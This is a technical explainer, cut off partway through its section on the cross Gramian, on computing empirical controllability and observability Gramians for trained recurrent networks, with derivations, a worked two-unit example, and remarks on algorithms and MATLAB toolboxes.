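# Empirical Gramians for trained recurrent networks

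## Recurrent networks as controlled systems, and the Gramians of a linear one

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries everything it retains about earlier items from step to step in a vector of numbers, its hidden state. This vector may have hundreds of entries, but the inputs may rarely push it along some directions, and the output may not depend on others. An empirical Gramian is a matrix that measures how strongly inputs drive each direction or how strongly each direction affects later outputs. To compute one, an analyst perturbs the inputs for the first kind or the starting state for the second, simulates the network forward, and averages products of the responses. The eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues are the directions where the measured effect is strongest.

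The method comes from control theory, where engineers use Gramians to shrink large models of circuits, chemical processes and flexible beams. For linear systems, Gramians have exact formulas and a clear meaning in terms of energy. The empirical version is meant to preserve that meaning where the formulas no longer apply, so the linear case comes first.

### The state-space form

Let $u(t)$ be the input at step $t$, $h(t)$ the hidden state and $y(t)$ the output. A recurrent network is then a pair of functions,

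$$h(t+1) = f(h(t), u(t)), \qquad y(t) = g(h(t)),$$

where $f$ contains the trained recurrent weights and $g$ is the readout. In an LSTM (long short-term memory network, whose gates regulate what its memory keeps) $h$ has to include the cell state, because the next step depends on it. Albertini and Sontag (1992), in *State Observability in Recurrent Neural Networks*, studied the basic form $h(t+1) = \sigma(Ah(t) + Bu(t))$, $y(t) = Ch(t)$, in which a scalar function $\sigma$ acts on each unit separately. With tanh for $\sigma$, this is the standard simple recurrent network.

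Control engineers treat $u$ as chosen by a controller, but in a trained network it is data. *Empirical Minimal-Realisation Compression of Deep Neural Networks via Controllability-Observability Tests* (2026) gives this as one reason the classical theory must be adapted for neural networks. The classical Gramian treats all input sequences of equal energy as equally available, but in text and sensor readings some sequences are more likely than others.

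The state-space form allows two experiments. One is to change the input $u$ and observe the state $h$. The other is to change $h$ directly. The experimenter stops the network at step $t$, replaces $h(t)$ with $h(t) + \delta$, and resumes the run with the same weights and later inputs. The effect of $\delta$ is the difference between the outputs of the altered run and those of the original. Because the experimenter sets the state directly, $h(t) + \delta$ need not be a state that any input could have produced.

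The hidden state is a natural place to split the path from inputs to outputs because it separates past and future (Frazzoli, 2011, *Balanced Realization*). Given $h(t)$ and the future inputs, earlier inputs add nothing to a prediction of later outputs. An earlier input can therefore affect a later output only through the state, and there is one Gramian for the step from input to state and another for the step from state to output.

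### Two Gramians, two energies

Now let both functions be linear:

$$h(t+1) = A h(t) + B u(t), \qquad y(t) = C h(t).$$

Some trained networks really do contain such systems. Chahine, Rus and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious Case of In-Training Compression of State Space Models*, work with linear recurrent units, sequence layers whose state update is exactly linear and whose nonlinearities sit outside the recurrence. Assume that every eigenvalue of $A$ has magnitude below 1, so that disturbances die out. The controllability Gramian $P$ (some authors write "reachability Gramian") and the observability Gramian $Q$ are

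$$P = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} A^k B B^\top (A^\top)^k, \qquad Q = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} (A^\top)^k C^\top C A^k.$$

The columns of $A^k B$ are what remains in the state, $k$ steps on, of a unit pulse in each input channel; $P$ adds up their outer products. Multiplying the sum for $P$ by $A$ on the left and $A^\top$ on the right shifts every term along by one, and only the first term, $BB^\top$, goes missing. The same trick works for $Q$. So the two matrices satisfy the Lyapunov equations

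$$A P A^\top - P + B B^\top = 0, \qquad A^\top Q A - Q + C^\top C = 0.$$

These are linear in the unknown entries, and a standard solver gets the infinite sums exactly without simulating anything.

What $P$ means is easiest to see by asking how much input it takes to put the network in a given state. Stanford's *Controllability and state transfer* (2003) has the derivation. Start from $h(0) = 0$. After $t$ steps the state equals $M_t U$, where $M_t = [B,\ AB,\ \ldots,\ A^{t-1}B]$ and $U$ stacks the inputs with the latest on top. Usually many input sequences lead to the same target $h^*$. The one with the smallest sum of squares is $U = M_t^\top (M_t M_t^\top)^{-1} h^*$, and its energy is $h^{*\top}(M_t M_t^\top)^{-1}h^*$. But $M_t M_t^\top$ is just the sum for $P$ cut off after $t$ terms. With no limit on time, then, the least input energy is

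$$E_{\text{in}}(h^*) = h^{*\top} P^{-1} h^*,$$

provided that inputs can reach every direction, so that the inverse exists. Extending the horizon adds terms to the sum and can only lower the cost.

The matching fact for $Q$ takes one line. Start the network at $h_0$ with no input; the output at step $k$ is $CA^k h_0$, and the squared outputs add up to

$$E_{\text{out}}(h_0) = h_0^\top Q h_0.$$

Because the system is linear, an intervention $\delta$ on the state changes the output $k$ steps later by $CA^k\delta$, regardless of the original state and the inputs that follow. The total squared effect of the intervention on the outputs is therefore $\delta^\top Q \delta$ at any point on any trajectory. In a nonlinear network, this effect can depend on both the state and the later inputs.

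In *Neuroscience out of control*, Kao and Hennequin (2019) apply both matrices to neural circuits. They interpret $v^\top Q v$ as the output energy evoked by a pulse along direction $v$, and $P$ as the covariance of the activity that results from stimulating each input channel in turn. The eigenvectors of $P$ are therefore principal components of that activity, and running principal component analysis on hidden states is close to inspecting $P$ alone.

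Choosing which directions to keep requires both $P$ and $Q$. If a direction has a large share of $P$ and none of $Q$, the state moves a lot along it without ever changing the output. If it has a large share of $Q$ and none of $P$, movement along it would change the output, but no input produces that movement. Deleting either kind of direction leaves the input-output behaviour intact. Krener, in *Reduced Order Modeling of Nonlinear Control Systems*, explains that the classical ranking keeps the states with the most output energy per unit of input energy, which are those with the largest ratio $h^\top Q h \,/\, h^\top P^{-1} h$.

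### Hankel singular values and balanced truncation

The largest value of that ratio is the largest eigenvalue of $PQ$. The square roots of the eigenvalues of $PQ$, in decreasing order $\sigma_1 \ge \dots \ge \sigma_n$, are the Hankel singular values. Frazzoli shows that they are the nonzero singular values of the Hankel operator, the infinite matrix that maps past inputs to future outputs. They therefore depend only on the input-output map, not on the coordinates chosen for the hidden state.

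The individual Gramians depend on the choice of coordinates for the hidden state. If $h = Tz$ for an invertible matrix $T$, then in the new coordinates $P$ becomes $T^{-1} P T^{-\top}$ and $Q$ becomes $T^\top Q T$. Their product becomes $T^{-1} P Q T$, which has the same eigenvalues as $PQ$. For example, if we multiply one hidden unit's incoming weights by ten and divide its outgoing weights by ten, leaving its connection to itself unchanged, the network computes the same outputs. But that unit's diagonal entry in $P$ increases by a factor of one hundred, its diagonal entry in $Q$ decreases by the same factor, and the eigenvectors of both matrices generally change direction. A ranking based on one Gramian alone therefore partly reflects an arbitrary choice of coordinates.

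Balanced truncation uses this freedom. Moore (1981), in *Principal component analysis in linear systems*, introduced it to address a weakness in Rudolf Kalman's earlier theory, which classified directions as controllable or not and observable or not. Arbitrarily small changes to a model can change the dimensions of those subspaces. Moore replaced this yes-or-no classification with a graded measure and found coordinates in which the model is "internally balanced", meaning that both Gramians equal the same diagonal matrix $\Sigma = \mathrm{diag}(\sigma_1, \ldots, \sigma_n)$. One way to find these coordinates is to factor $Q = R^\top R$, diagonalise $RPR^\top = V\Sigma^2V^\top$ with $V$ orthogonal, and set $T = R^{-1}V\Sigma^{1/2}$. In these coordinates a direction that is hard to reach is also hard to observe, so a single ranking by $\sigma_i$ is enough to choose which directions to remove.

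Truncation keeps the first $r$ coordinates and deletes the matching rows and columns of the transformed $A$, $B$ and $C$. If $\sigma_r > \sigma_{r+1}$, the smaller system is stable, and its error obeys

$$\sigma_{r+1} \;\le\; \|G - G_r\|_\infty \;\le\; 2\sum_{i>r} \sigma_i,$$

where $G$ and $G_r$ are the full and reduced systems and the norm is the worst-case ratio of output error to input size. Scherpen (2023), in *(Nonlinear) balanced truncation*, credits the upper bound to Keith Glover's work of 1984. It holds for every input, and it is available before anyone runs the reduced model. In practice the saving can be large: Kao and Hennequin show a linear model of 200 neurons that shrinks to 8 dimensions with almost identical outputs, though that is a constructed circuit model and not a network trained on a task.

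### A network of two units

Everything above fits in an example small enough to do by hand. Take

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \quad B = \begin{pmatrix} 0.1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad C = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Unit 1 has a long memory, a weak input connection and a strong output connection. Unit 2 forgets quickly, takes in the input at full strength and barely reaches the output. When $A$ is diagonal with entries $\lambda_i$, the Lyapunov equations have an entry-by-entry solution, which Chahine and colleagues use for their own networks: $P_{ij} = (BB^\top)_{ij}/(1 - \lambda_i\lambda_j)$, and likewise for $Q$ with $C^\top C$. The top-left entry of $P$, for instance, is $0.01/(1 - 0.81) \approx 0.053$. In full,

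$$P \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0.053 & 0.182 \\ 0.182 & 1.333 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Q \approx \begin{pmatrix} 5.263 & 0.182 \\ 0.182 & 0.013 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Unit 1 is hard to control but easy to observe, and unit 2 is the reverse. Reaching the state $(1, 0)$ takes an input energy of about 35.9, compared with 1.4 for $(0, 1)$. The output energy is 5.26 starting from $(1, 0)$ and only 0.013 starting from $(0, 1)$. Reaching $(1, 0)$ takes so much energy partly because unit 2 must finish at zero, and every input affects unit 2 ten times as strongly as unit 1. If unit 2 can finish anywhere, the energy falls to 19. Reaching $(1, 0)$ in two steps takes far more energy, about 781, because the inputs must be 25 and then −12.5.

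The Hankel singular values are about 0.597 and 0.062, so one direction does most of the work. It is not either unit. Let $z_1 = \sqrt{10}\,h_1$ and $z_2 = h_2/\sqrt{10}$, a pure rescaling. The input and output weights all become 0.316, and both Gramians turn into the same matrix,

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.526 & 0.182 \\ 0.182 & 0.133 \end{pmatrix},$$

whose eigenvalues are 0.597 and 0.062 again. The eigenvectors have moved, though. Before the rescaling the leading eigenvector of $P$ lay within 8 degrees of unit 2's axis and that of $Q$ within 2 degrees of unit 1's. Now they coincide, about 21 degrees from unit 1's axis.

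Rotating to that shared direction and dropping the other gives a one-unit network, $z(t+1) = 0.847\,z(t) + 0.410\,u(t)$ with $y(t) = 0.410\,z(t)$. With a constant input of 1, the original network settles at an output of 1.2 and the reduced one at about 1.096. The gap of 0.104 is within the guaranteed bound of 0.124. Deleting unit 2 from the original network instead would give an output of 1.0. Ranking units by how much they vary would lead to keeping unit 2 and deleting unit 1, which would give an output of 0.2.

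The example is lopsided by design, but the mismatch also occurs in more realistic models. Kao and Hennequin cite work on cortical circuits with balanced excitation and inhibition, in which the most observable directions are orthogonal to the most controllable ones.

### Why tanh and gates break the formulas

All of this depends on the same matrix $A$ carrying a disturbance forward at every step, so that $k$ steps multiply it by $A^k$. In a tanh network, the Jacobian $\mathrm{diag}(1 - h_i(t+1)^2)\,A$ carries a small disturbance forward, and it changes with the state and the input. A unit near saturation passes on almost nothing, so a direction that is easy to observe from one state can be nearly unobservable from another. After $k$ steps the disturbance has been multiplied by $k$ different matrices, and this description holds only for small disturbances. Gates make the dependence on state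 and input stronger because they multiply parts of the state by functions of the current input. Without a single $A$, there is no series to sum and no Lyapunov equation of the kind above. Some models with linear updates have the same problem. Chahine and colleagues note that the matrices in "selective" state space models depend on the input.

A nonlinear network also allows fewer changes of coordinates. A linear network's input-output behaviour fixes its weights only up to a change of basis. Albertini and Sontag report that, for a sufficiently nonlinear $\sigma$ and under minimality assumptions, it fixes them up to a small number of symmetries. Tanh acts on each unit separately, so a rotated tanh network is no longer a tanh network. Their paper also shows that linear analysis of the same matrices can give the wrong answer. If $A$ is the identity and a single output reads every unit with a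 nonzero weight, the linear system's states cannot all be distinguished from its input-output behaviour. The sigmoidal system's states can be, as long as the units' input weights are nonzero and differ in size. Their test is exact, but it gives only a yes-or-no answer, not a ranking.

One solution is to linearise the network. *From Black-Box to White-Box* (2025) does this at a single operating point and takes $C^\top C$ as the observability Gramian, where $C$ is the Jacobian of the output with respect to the hidden units. This is the first term of the sum for $Q$, and it describes the network only near the chosen point. Himpe (2016), in *emgr*, warns that linearising at a steady state can also obscure a system's transient behaviour, which is most of what there is to study in a network that processes sequences.

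The exact alternative uses the two energies without the matrices. $E_{\text{in}}$ and $E_{\text{out}}$ are still defined for a nonlinear system, but they are no longer quadratic. In continuous time, as Scherpen explains, $E_{\text{in}}$ solves a Hamilton–Jacobi equation and $E_{\text{out}}$ solves a nonlinear counterpart of the Lyapunov equation. These are partial differential equations with one variable per hidden unit, and Himpe judges them infeasible for large systems. Even with a solution, the ranking would remain ambiguous, because the functions that replace the Hankel singular values are not unique away from the equilibrium, as Krener points out.

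Himpe presents simulation as the compromise. We can simulate responses to pulses for any $f$ that a computer can run, and for a stable linear system, averages computed from these responses reproduce $P$ and $Q$. For a nonlinear system, the choice of average matters because the Gramians have several definitions that agree only in the linear case. Kao and Hennequin expect that no nonlinear extension will preserve them all.

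## Computing the controllability and observability Gramians from perturbed runs

Most later work builds on the average that Lall, Marsden and Glavaski introduced in *Empirical Model Reduction of Controlled Nonlinear Systems* (1999). They extended a technique from fluid dynamics in which an analyst simulates a flow, collects snapshots and keeps the patterns with the most energy. That technique ignores outputs, so they added a second batch of simulations to measure them. Their journal version, *A subspace approach to balanced truncation for model reduction* (2002), also allows data from physical experiments. In both papers, they tested the method on a nonlinear mechanical system, not on a neural network.

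### The original construction

The definitions below follow the restatement by Condon and Ivanov (2006) in *Empirical balanced truncation of nonlinear systems*. The system runs in continuous time, with $p$ inputs, $n$ state variables and operating point zero. There is one perturbation, $c_m T_l e_i$, for each combination of a direction (a unit vector $e_i$), a rotation (one of the orthogonal matrices $T_1, \ldots, T_K$) and a scale (one of the positive numbers $c_1, \ldots, c_M$). If the identity is the only rotation, each perturbation changes a single coordinate, but other rotations can change several at once. Condon and Ivanov say the perturbations are meant to probe the whole region of feasible inputs and starting states.

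For the controllability Gramian, the perturbation is an impulse in the input, $u(t) = c_m T_l e_i\,\delta(t)$, where $\delta$ is Dirac's delta function, an infinitely brief pulse of total size 1. The analyst records the state response $h^{ilm}(t)$, subtracts its long-run time average $\bar h^{ilm}$ and multiplies the result by its own transpose:

$$\hat P = \frac{1}{KM}\sum_{l=1}^{K}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{1}{c_m^2}\sum_{i=1}^{p}\int_0^\infty \big(h^{ilm}(t)-\bar h^{ilm}\big)\big(h^{ilm}(t)-\bar h^{ilm}\big)^\top dt.$$

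Dividing by $c_m^2$ makes the responses to large and small pulses comparable. The formula averages over rotations and scales but sums over the input channels, so averaging over all the runs gives a matrix too small by a factor of $p$.

For the observability Gramian there is no input. The system starts at $h(0) = c_m T_l e_i$, where the unit vectors and rotations now have the dimension of the state, and the analyst records the outputs $y^{ilm}(t)$:

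$$\hat Q = \frac{1}{KM}\sum_{l=1}^{K}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{1}{c_m^2}\,T_l\left(\int_0^\infty \Psi^{lm}(t)\,dt\right)T_l^\top, \qquad \Psi^{lm}_{ij}(t) = \big(y^{ilm}(t)-\bar y^{ilm}\big)^\top\big(y^{jlm}(t)-\bar y^{jlm}\big).$$

Each run supplies a complete term of $\hat P$, because it records the whole state. A term of $\hat Q$ requires all $n$ runs with the same rotation and scale, because entry $(i,j)$ of $\Psi$ compares the outputs of two runs, one started along direction $i$ and the other along direction $j$. The factors $T_l$ and $T_l^\top$ then convert $\Psi$ from the rotated coordinates back to the original ones.

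### Two algorithms for a recurrent network

In discrete time, the impulse becomes an ordinary number added to the input for one step, and the integrals become sums. Van den Berg and Bosgra (2002) gave this version in *Generalized Empirical Gramians for Trajectory Relevant Nonlinear Model Reduction* and replaced the time average with the steady state. The procedure below does the same for a recurrent network with state update $f$ and readout $g$, run for $N$ time steps.

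To estimate the controllability Gramian:

1. Choose a constant input $u^*$ and run the network until the hidden state settles at a fixed point $h^* = f(h^*, u^*)$. Choose the scales and the $p \times p$ rotations, and set $\hat P$ to an $n \times n$ matrix of zeros.
2. For each rotation $T_l$, scale $c_m$ and input channel $i$, start at $h(0) = h^*$. Feed in $u(0) = u^* + c_m T_l e_i$, then $u(t) = u^*$ at every later step.
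3. Record $h(1), \ldots, h(N)$, subtract $h^*$ from each, and put the results side by side as the columns of an $n \times N$ matrix $D$.
4. Add $DD^\top/(KMc_m^2)$ to $\hat P$.

To estimate the observability Gramian:

1. Keep the same $u^*$ and $h^*$, and compute $y^* = g(h^*)$. Choose scales and $n \times n$ rotations, and set $\hat Q$ to an $n \times n$ matrix of zeros.
2. For each rotation $T_l$ and scale $c_m$, make $n$ runs. Run $i$ starts at $h(0) = h^* + c_m T_l e_i$ and receives $u^*$ at every step.
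3. In each run, record $y(0), \ldots, y(N-1)$, subtract $y^*$ from each, and stack the results into one long vector. This vector is column $i$ of a matrix $Y$.
4. When all $n$ columns are in place, add $T_l\,Y^\top Y\,T_l^\top/(KMc_m^2)$ to $\hat Q$.

The state sum starts at $h(1)$ and the output sum at $y(0)$ because an input at step 0 first affects $h(1)$, while a change to $h(0)$ affects $y(0)$ immediately. Starting the output sum at $y(1)$ would leave out the direct effect of the hidden state on the readout.

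Van den Berg and Bosgra point out that perturbing the starting state can produce impossible values, such as a negative concentration in a chemical reactor, and that earlier papers on the method had not addressed this. The same can happen in a tanh network, whose units always stay between −1 and 1. If a unit rests at 0.9, adding a perturbation of 0.2 puts it at 1.1, a value the network cannot produce.

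### Why a linear network gives back the ordinary Gramians

Suppose that $f$ and $g$ are linear, with matrices $A$, $B$ and $C$, and that every eigenvalue of $A$ has magnitude below 1. Deviations from the operating point then follow the same linear equations, so after a pulse

$$h(t) - h^* = c_m A^{t-1} B\, T_l e_i.$$

Multiply this by its transpose, divide by $c_m^2$ and add up the input channels:

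$$\sum_{i=1}^{p} A^{t-1}B\,T_l e_i e_i^\top T_l^\top B^\top (A^\top)^{t-1} = A^{t-1}B\,T_l\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{p} e_i e_i^\top\Big)T_l^\top B^\top (A^\top)^{t-1} = A^{t-1}BB^\top(A^\top)^{t-1}.$$

The scale cancels in the division. The sum in brackets is the identity matrix, and $T_l T_l^\top$ is the identity because $T_l$ is orthogonal. Every rotation and scale therefore gives the same matrix, and averaging the $KM$ copies changes nothing. Summing over $t$ from 1 to $N$ gives the first $N$ terms of the series for $P$, and this partial sum converges to $P$ as $N$ grows.

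In run $i$, the output deviation is $y(t) - y^* = c_m C A^t\, T_l e_i$. Entry $(i,j)$ of $Y^\top Y/c_m^2$ is then $e_i^\top T_l^\top Q_N T_l e_j$, where $Q_N$ is the sum of the first $N$ terms of $Q$. The full matrix is $T_l^\top Q_N T_l$, and multiplying it by $T_l$ on the left and $T_l^\top$ on the right gives $Q_N$.

A linear network therefore needs only one rotation and one scale. The extra runs matter only when the network is nonlinear, and any difference in results between scales is a sign of nonlinearity.

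The proof also uses the same $A$ at every step. Condon and Ivanov note that for a linear system whose matrices change over time, the original definition of the empirical Gramian does not give the standard controllability Gramian. The standard Gramian adds up the effects, at one fixed time, of pulses at all earlier times, while the empirical one adds up the states at all times after a pulse at one fixed time. These sums agree when the dynamics never change, but a recurrent network linearised along a varying input sequence has a different Jacobian at each step.

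### Checking the proof on the two-unit network

The two-unit linear network from the previous section has $A = \mathrm{diag}(0.9, 0.5)$, $B = (0.1, 1)^\top$ and $C = (1, 0.1)$. If it starts at zero and receives a pulse of size 2, its next three states are $(0.2, 2)$, $(0.18, 1)$ and $(0.162, 0.5)$. The squares of the first unit's responses are 0.04, 0.0324 and 0.0262, which add up to 0.0986. Dividing by the squared pulse size, 4, gives 0.0247 for the top-left entry of $\hat P$. A pulse of size 1 gives the same number.

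For $\hat Q$, start at $(2, 0)$ and then at $(0, 2)$. The outputs are 2, 1.8 and 1.62 in the first run, and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 in the second. The products of matching outputs add up to 0.661, which gives an off-diagonal entry of 0.165 after division by 4. Longer runs approach the exact values:

| Steps | $\hat P_{11}$ | $\hat P_{12}$ | $\hat P_{22}$ | $\hat Q_{11}$ | $\hat Q_{12}$ | $\hat Q_{22}$ |
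|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0100 | 0.100 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.100 | 0.0100 |
| 3 | 0.0247 | 0.165 | 1.313 | 2.466 | 0.165 | 0.0131 |
| 5 | 0.0343 | 0.178 | 1.332 | 3.428 | 0.178 | 0.0133 |
| 20 | 0.0519 | 0.182 | 1.333 | 5.185 | 0.182 | 0.0133 |
| Exact | 0.0526 | 0.182 | 1.333 | 5.263 | 0.182 | 0.0133 |

After five steps the entries for the fast unit are within 0.1 per cent of their limits, but those for the slow unit have reached only 65 per cent. The part of $P$ missing after $N$ steps is $A^N P (A^\top)^N$, so the slowest direction determines how long the runs must be. Here the slow unit's entries are within 1 per cent of their limits after 22 steps.

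A short horizon therefore understates long memory. In the two-unit network, it also moves the Hankel singular values further apart. Five steps give 0.445 and 0.031, a ratio of 14, while the exact ratio is about 10. The leading direction in balanced coordinates turns from 21 to 30 degrees off unit 1's axis. Keil and Gouzé, in *Model reduction of modular systems using balancing methods*, consider the use of a short horizon a minor problem. They expect short runs to bring the singular values closer together while leaving the change of coordinates good enough to use.

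### What a finite horizon does to the time average

The algorithms above subtract the steady state, but the original definition subtracts a time average. Over unlimited time this makes no difference in a stable linear system, because the response dies out and its average is zero. Over $N$ steps the average is not zero. If $d(t)$ is the deviation from the operating point and $s$ is the sum of $d(1), \ldots, d(N)$, then subtracting the average turns the sum of outer products into

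$$\sum_{t=1}^{N} d(t)d(t)^\top - \frac{1}{N}\,ss^\top.$$

The second term can only lower the energy measured along any direction, and it shrinks no faster than $1/N$, far more slowly than the truncation error. For a unit with eigenvalue $\lambda$ in a diagonal network, the fraction of energy lost is about $(1+\lambda)/((1-\lambda)N)$ once $N$ is large, which is $19/N$ for the slow unit in the example. Getting within 1 per cent takes about 1,900 steps with the time average, compared with 22 without it.

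Subtracting the average does much more damage on short runs. After five steps, it cuts $\hat P_{11}$ from 0.0343 to 0.0007 and $\hat Q_{11}$ from 3.43 to 0.07, so the fast unit now appears to matter most. Balanced truncation to one dimension then picks a direction 71 degrees from unit 1's axis. For a constant input of 1, the resulting network outputs 0.35, while the full network outputs 1.2 and the correct reduction outputs 1.096. Over a few steps, a slowly fading memory is almost constant, and subtracting the average removes constants. A unit with eigenvalue 1, which would hold its input forever, would disappear from both matrices.

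Himpe defines the average over the simulated horizon and states that the result equals the linear Gramian, but strictly the equality holds only as the horizon grows. This matters especially for recurrent networks, which are often trained to hold information for longer than an analyst may simulate.

The observability Gramian can be computed without choosing a centre. *Optimal Fiducial Marker Placement for Satellite Proximity Operations Using Observability Gramians* (2025) perturbs each starting coordinate by $+\epsilon$ and $-\epsilon$, takes the difference between the two output sequences and divides the products of these differences by $4\epsilon^2$. Taking the difference cancels any centre common to both runs. It also cancels the part of the response that is the same for both signs, such as a term in $\epsilon^2$. The original formula, with the identity and its negative as rotations, uses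 the same runs but keeps that part of the response. The two versions agree for a linear network but can differ for a nonlinear one.

### Covariance matrices and step inputs

Juergen Hahn and Thomas Edgar found that the original construction assumes a steady state at zero and works only for control-affine systems, in which the rate of change of the state depends linearly on the input. Condon and Ivanov explain the restriction to control-affine systems. If the equations contain $u^2$, the response to an impulse requires the square of a delta function, which is undefined.

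Hahn and Edgar (2002), in *Balancing Approach to Minimal Realization and Model Reduction of Stable Nonlinear Systems*, therefore introduced covariance matrices, which describe a system within a chosen operating region. The full definition appears in Hahn, Kruger and Edgar (2002), in *Application of Model Reduction for Model Predictive Control*. The input becomes

$$u(t) = u^* + c_m T_l e_i\, v(t),$$

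where $v$ can have any shape, such as a step that switches on and stays on. The centre changes as well. A step moves the system to a new steady state, and if the analyst kept subtracting the old one, the sum would grow without limit. Hahn and colleagues subtract a reference that depends on the input, which for a step is the new steady state. For observability they start at $h^* + c_m T_l e_i$ and subtract the output at which the system settles after the perturbation. The rest of the formulas stay the same. With impulses and a return to the original steady state, the covariance matrices are the empirical Gramians.

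With step inputs, the controllability covariance matrix differs from $P$ even in a linear network. After a step, the distance from the new steady state is $-c_m A^t (I-A)^{-1}B\,T_l e_i$, so the method computes the Gramian of a network whose input matrix is $(I-A)^{-1}B$ instead of $B$. In the two-unit example this replaces $(0.1, 1)$ with $(1, 2)$. Summing from $t = 0$ gives

$$\begin{pmatrix} 5.263 & 3.636 \\ 3.636 & 5.333 \end{pmatrix}.$$

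The slow unit's share of the diagonal is 50 per cent here and 4 per cent in $P$, because the slow unit accumulates a lasting input but not a brief one. Both matrices correctly describe the same network under different inputs. Hahn, Edgar and Marquardt (2003), in *Controllability and Observability Covariance Matrices for the Analysis and Order Reduction*, therefore claim agreement with balanced truncation only for linear systems with impulse inputs.

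Hahn, Kruger and Edgar compared step and impulse inputs on a simulated pair of chemical reactors with six state variables. They built a four-variable model from each kind of response, then tested both models by changing a valve position by 7 per cent. Both predicted the temperature better than a linearised model did. The step-based model was slightly better than the impulse-based one, which they attribute to the test itself being a step. When they used the two models inside a controller, the results were essentially indistinguishable. This suggests that the input shape matters less for some uses than for others, though the evidence comes from one small system.

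The restriction to control-affine systems matters less for a recurrent network. A tanh network is not affine in its input, but a one-step pulse has a finite value, so its square is finite too and the response always exists. The reason to use steps or other shapes is that they may resemble the network's real inputs more closely. *Gramians for a New Class of Nonlinear Control Systems Using Koopman* (2025) credits Himpe with lifting the restriction, but Himpe and Ohlberger (2013), in *A Unified Software Framework for Empirical Gramians*, trace the extension to arbitrary inputs back to Hahn and Edgar.

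Hahn's rule for the centre can hide lasting changes in the output of networks with several stable states. Suppose a network stores one bit by settling at one of two fixed points, and a perturbation pushes it from one to the other. The rule subtracts the output at the new fixed point, which removes the lasting change and leaves only the transition. Subtracting the output of the unperturbed run would keep the lasting change, but the total would then grow with the horizon.

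### How many runs it takes

Keil and Gouzé count one simulation for each combination of rotation, scale and direction, which gives $KMp$ runs for controllability and $KMn$ for observability. For a simple recurrent network with 256 hidden units and 3 inputs, using two rotations (the identity and its negative) and four scales, the controllability Gramian needs $2 \times 4 \times 3 = 24$ runs and the observability Gramian needs $2 \times 4 \times 256 = 2{,}048$. An LSTM with 256 units has 512 state variables, counting the cell state, so its observability Gramian needs 4,096 runs.

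One run per state variable is often too many in physical simulation. *Non-Intrusive Balancing for Data-Driven Model Reduction with Oblique Projections* (2026) calls this infeasible in high dimensions and instead uses a freely chosen set of starting states. If these are all the unit vectors, the paper's formula gives the observability Gramian of Lall, Marsden and Glavaski.

Recurrent networks of moderate size require much less computation. All 2,048 runs use the same weights and the same later inputs, so the analyst can run them as one batch. At about 66,000 multiplications per step of each run, 100 steps of the whole batch take roughly 14 billion multiplications, which is a small job for a modern processor. The computation becomes substantial when the analyst repeats the procedure at many operating points. A thousand operating points would require more than two million observability runs.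 If words are fed to the network as vectors with one entry per vocabulary item, the number of inputs, and therefore of controllability runs, can reach tens of thousands.

Other methods replace the separate pulses with one long, varied input. Van den Berg and Bosgra recorded the states during such a run and used least squares to work out what each past input contributed. They tested this on a simulated reactor with three state variables. For the linearised reactor, the largest entry of the controllability Gramian was 0.64969, compared with 0.64974 from the Lyapunov equation. They treated observability in the same way, using the starting states in the data and adding perturbations where those states did not cover every direction. The largest observability entry matched the Lyapunov value of 2,005 for the linearised reactor but was 19 per cent higher, at 2,392, for the nonlinear one.

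In *On Model Reduction via Empirical Balanced Truncation*, Lawrence, Myatt and Camphouse drive the system with a random input instead of perturbing its starting state. They record states and outputs and estimate the sequences $A^kB$ and $CA^kB$ as if the system were linear. These sequences are enough to build the balancing transformation. Using a single run of 1,024 input samples, they reduced a 99-variable model of Burgers' equation, a simple equation of fluid flow, to a nine-variable model whose outputs followed the original's with reasonable accuracy. In a trained network, though, if the inputs rarely excite some direction of the hidden state, a single run contains little information about how that direction affects the output. Setting the hidden state by hand measures the effect directly and requires no extra work in a network.

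### Software

The first of the two general toolboxes, *Nonlinear Model Reduction Routines for MATLAB* (Sun and Hahn, 2006), provides code for empirical Gramians, covariance matrices and the balancing transformation. It includes worked examples and has a free licence.

Christian Himpe's emgr, short for "empirical Gramian framework", has a wider scope. Himpe modelled its interface partly on Hahn's routines and released the first version in October 2012. It now computes seven types of Gramian: the controllability and observability Gramians, two forms of the cross Gramian, and three for analysing a model's parameters. The built-in inputs include impulses, steps, frequency sweeps, and random binary signals. The current version, 5.99, dates from April 2022 and runs in MATLAB and its free counterpart Octave. There has also been a Python version since version 5.6, released in January 2019 according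 to emgr (2022), although Himpe notes that it lacks the MATLAB version's more elaborate tests. The owner archived the code repository in September 2023, according to emgr's *Releases*, so it is now read-only.

The emgr toolbox differs from the original construction in two ways that affect results. First, it uses only positive and negative scales, without general rotations, so each run perturbs one input or one state variable. Himpe and Ohlberger concede that these perturbations may miss some dynamics, especially when state variables interact. Second, emgr subtracts nothing from the responses by default, which adds the operating point itself to the matrix when that point is non-zero. Users have to select the option to subtract the time average, as Lall, Marsden and Glavaski do, or the steady state, as Hahn and Edgar do.

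On the project's home page, Himpe remarks that a nonlinear input-output system corresponds to a recurrent neural network in data science. The bundled demonstrations include an electrical circuit, flexible space structures and orbits inside black holes, but no trained network. The toolbox takes a differential equation and a solver for it, so to use it on a recurrent network, a programmer has to supply a custom solver that applies $f$ once per time step instead of integrating it. Writing the two algorithms directly in an array library may be simpler. The two-unit network is a good first test in either case, because an error in the time indices, the scaling or the centring will make the computed Gramians differ from the exact ones.

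## The empirical cross Gramian

Balanced truncation uses two Gramians and a change of coordinates that makes them equal. For some systems, a single matrix, the cross Gramian, can replace both. K. V. Fernando and H. Nicholson introduced it in 1983 for linear systems with one input and one output. *Cross-Gramian-Based Combined State and Parameter Reduction for Large-Scale Control Systems* (Himpe and Ohlberger, 2014) extended its empirical version to several inputs and outputs. Most trained recurrent networks don't meet the conditions for using the cross Gramian, and a common workaround can return a matrix of zeros for a network that works normally.

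### The linear definition and its eigenvalues

For a linear network with as many outputs as inputs, the cross Gramian is

$$X = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} A^k B\,C A^k.$$

Each term combines the state's response to an input pulse, $A^kB$, with the output's response to a change in the state, $CA^k$. Shifting the sum by one term, as for $P$ and $Q$, gives $AXA - X + BC = 0$. Himpe and Ohlberger (2016) note in *Cross-Gramian-Based Model Reduction* that $X$ is generally neither symmetric nor positive semi-definite, so it is not strictly a Gramian.

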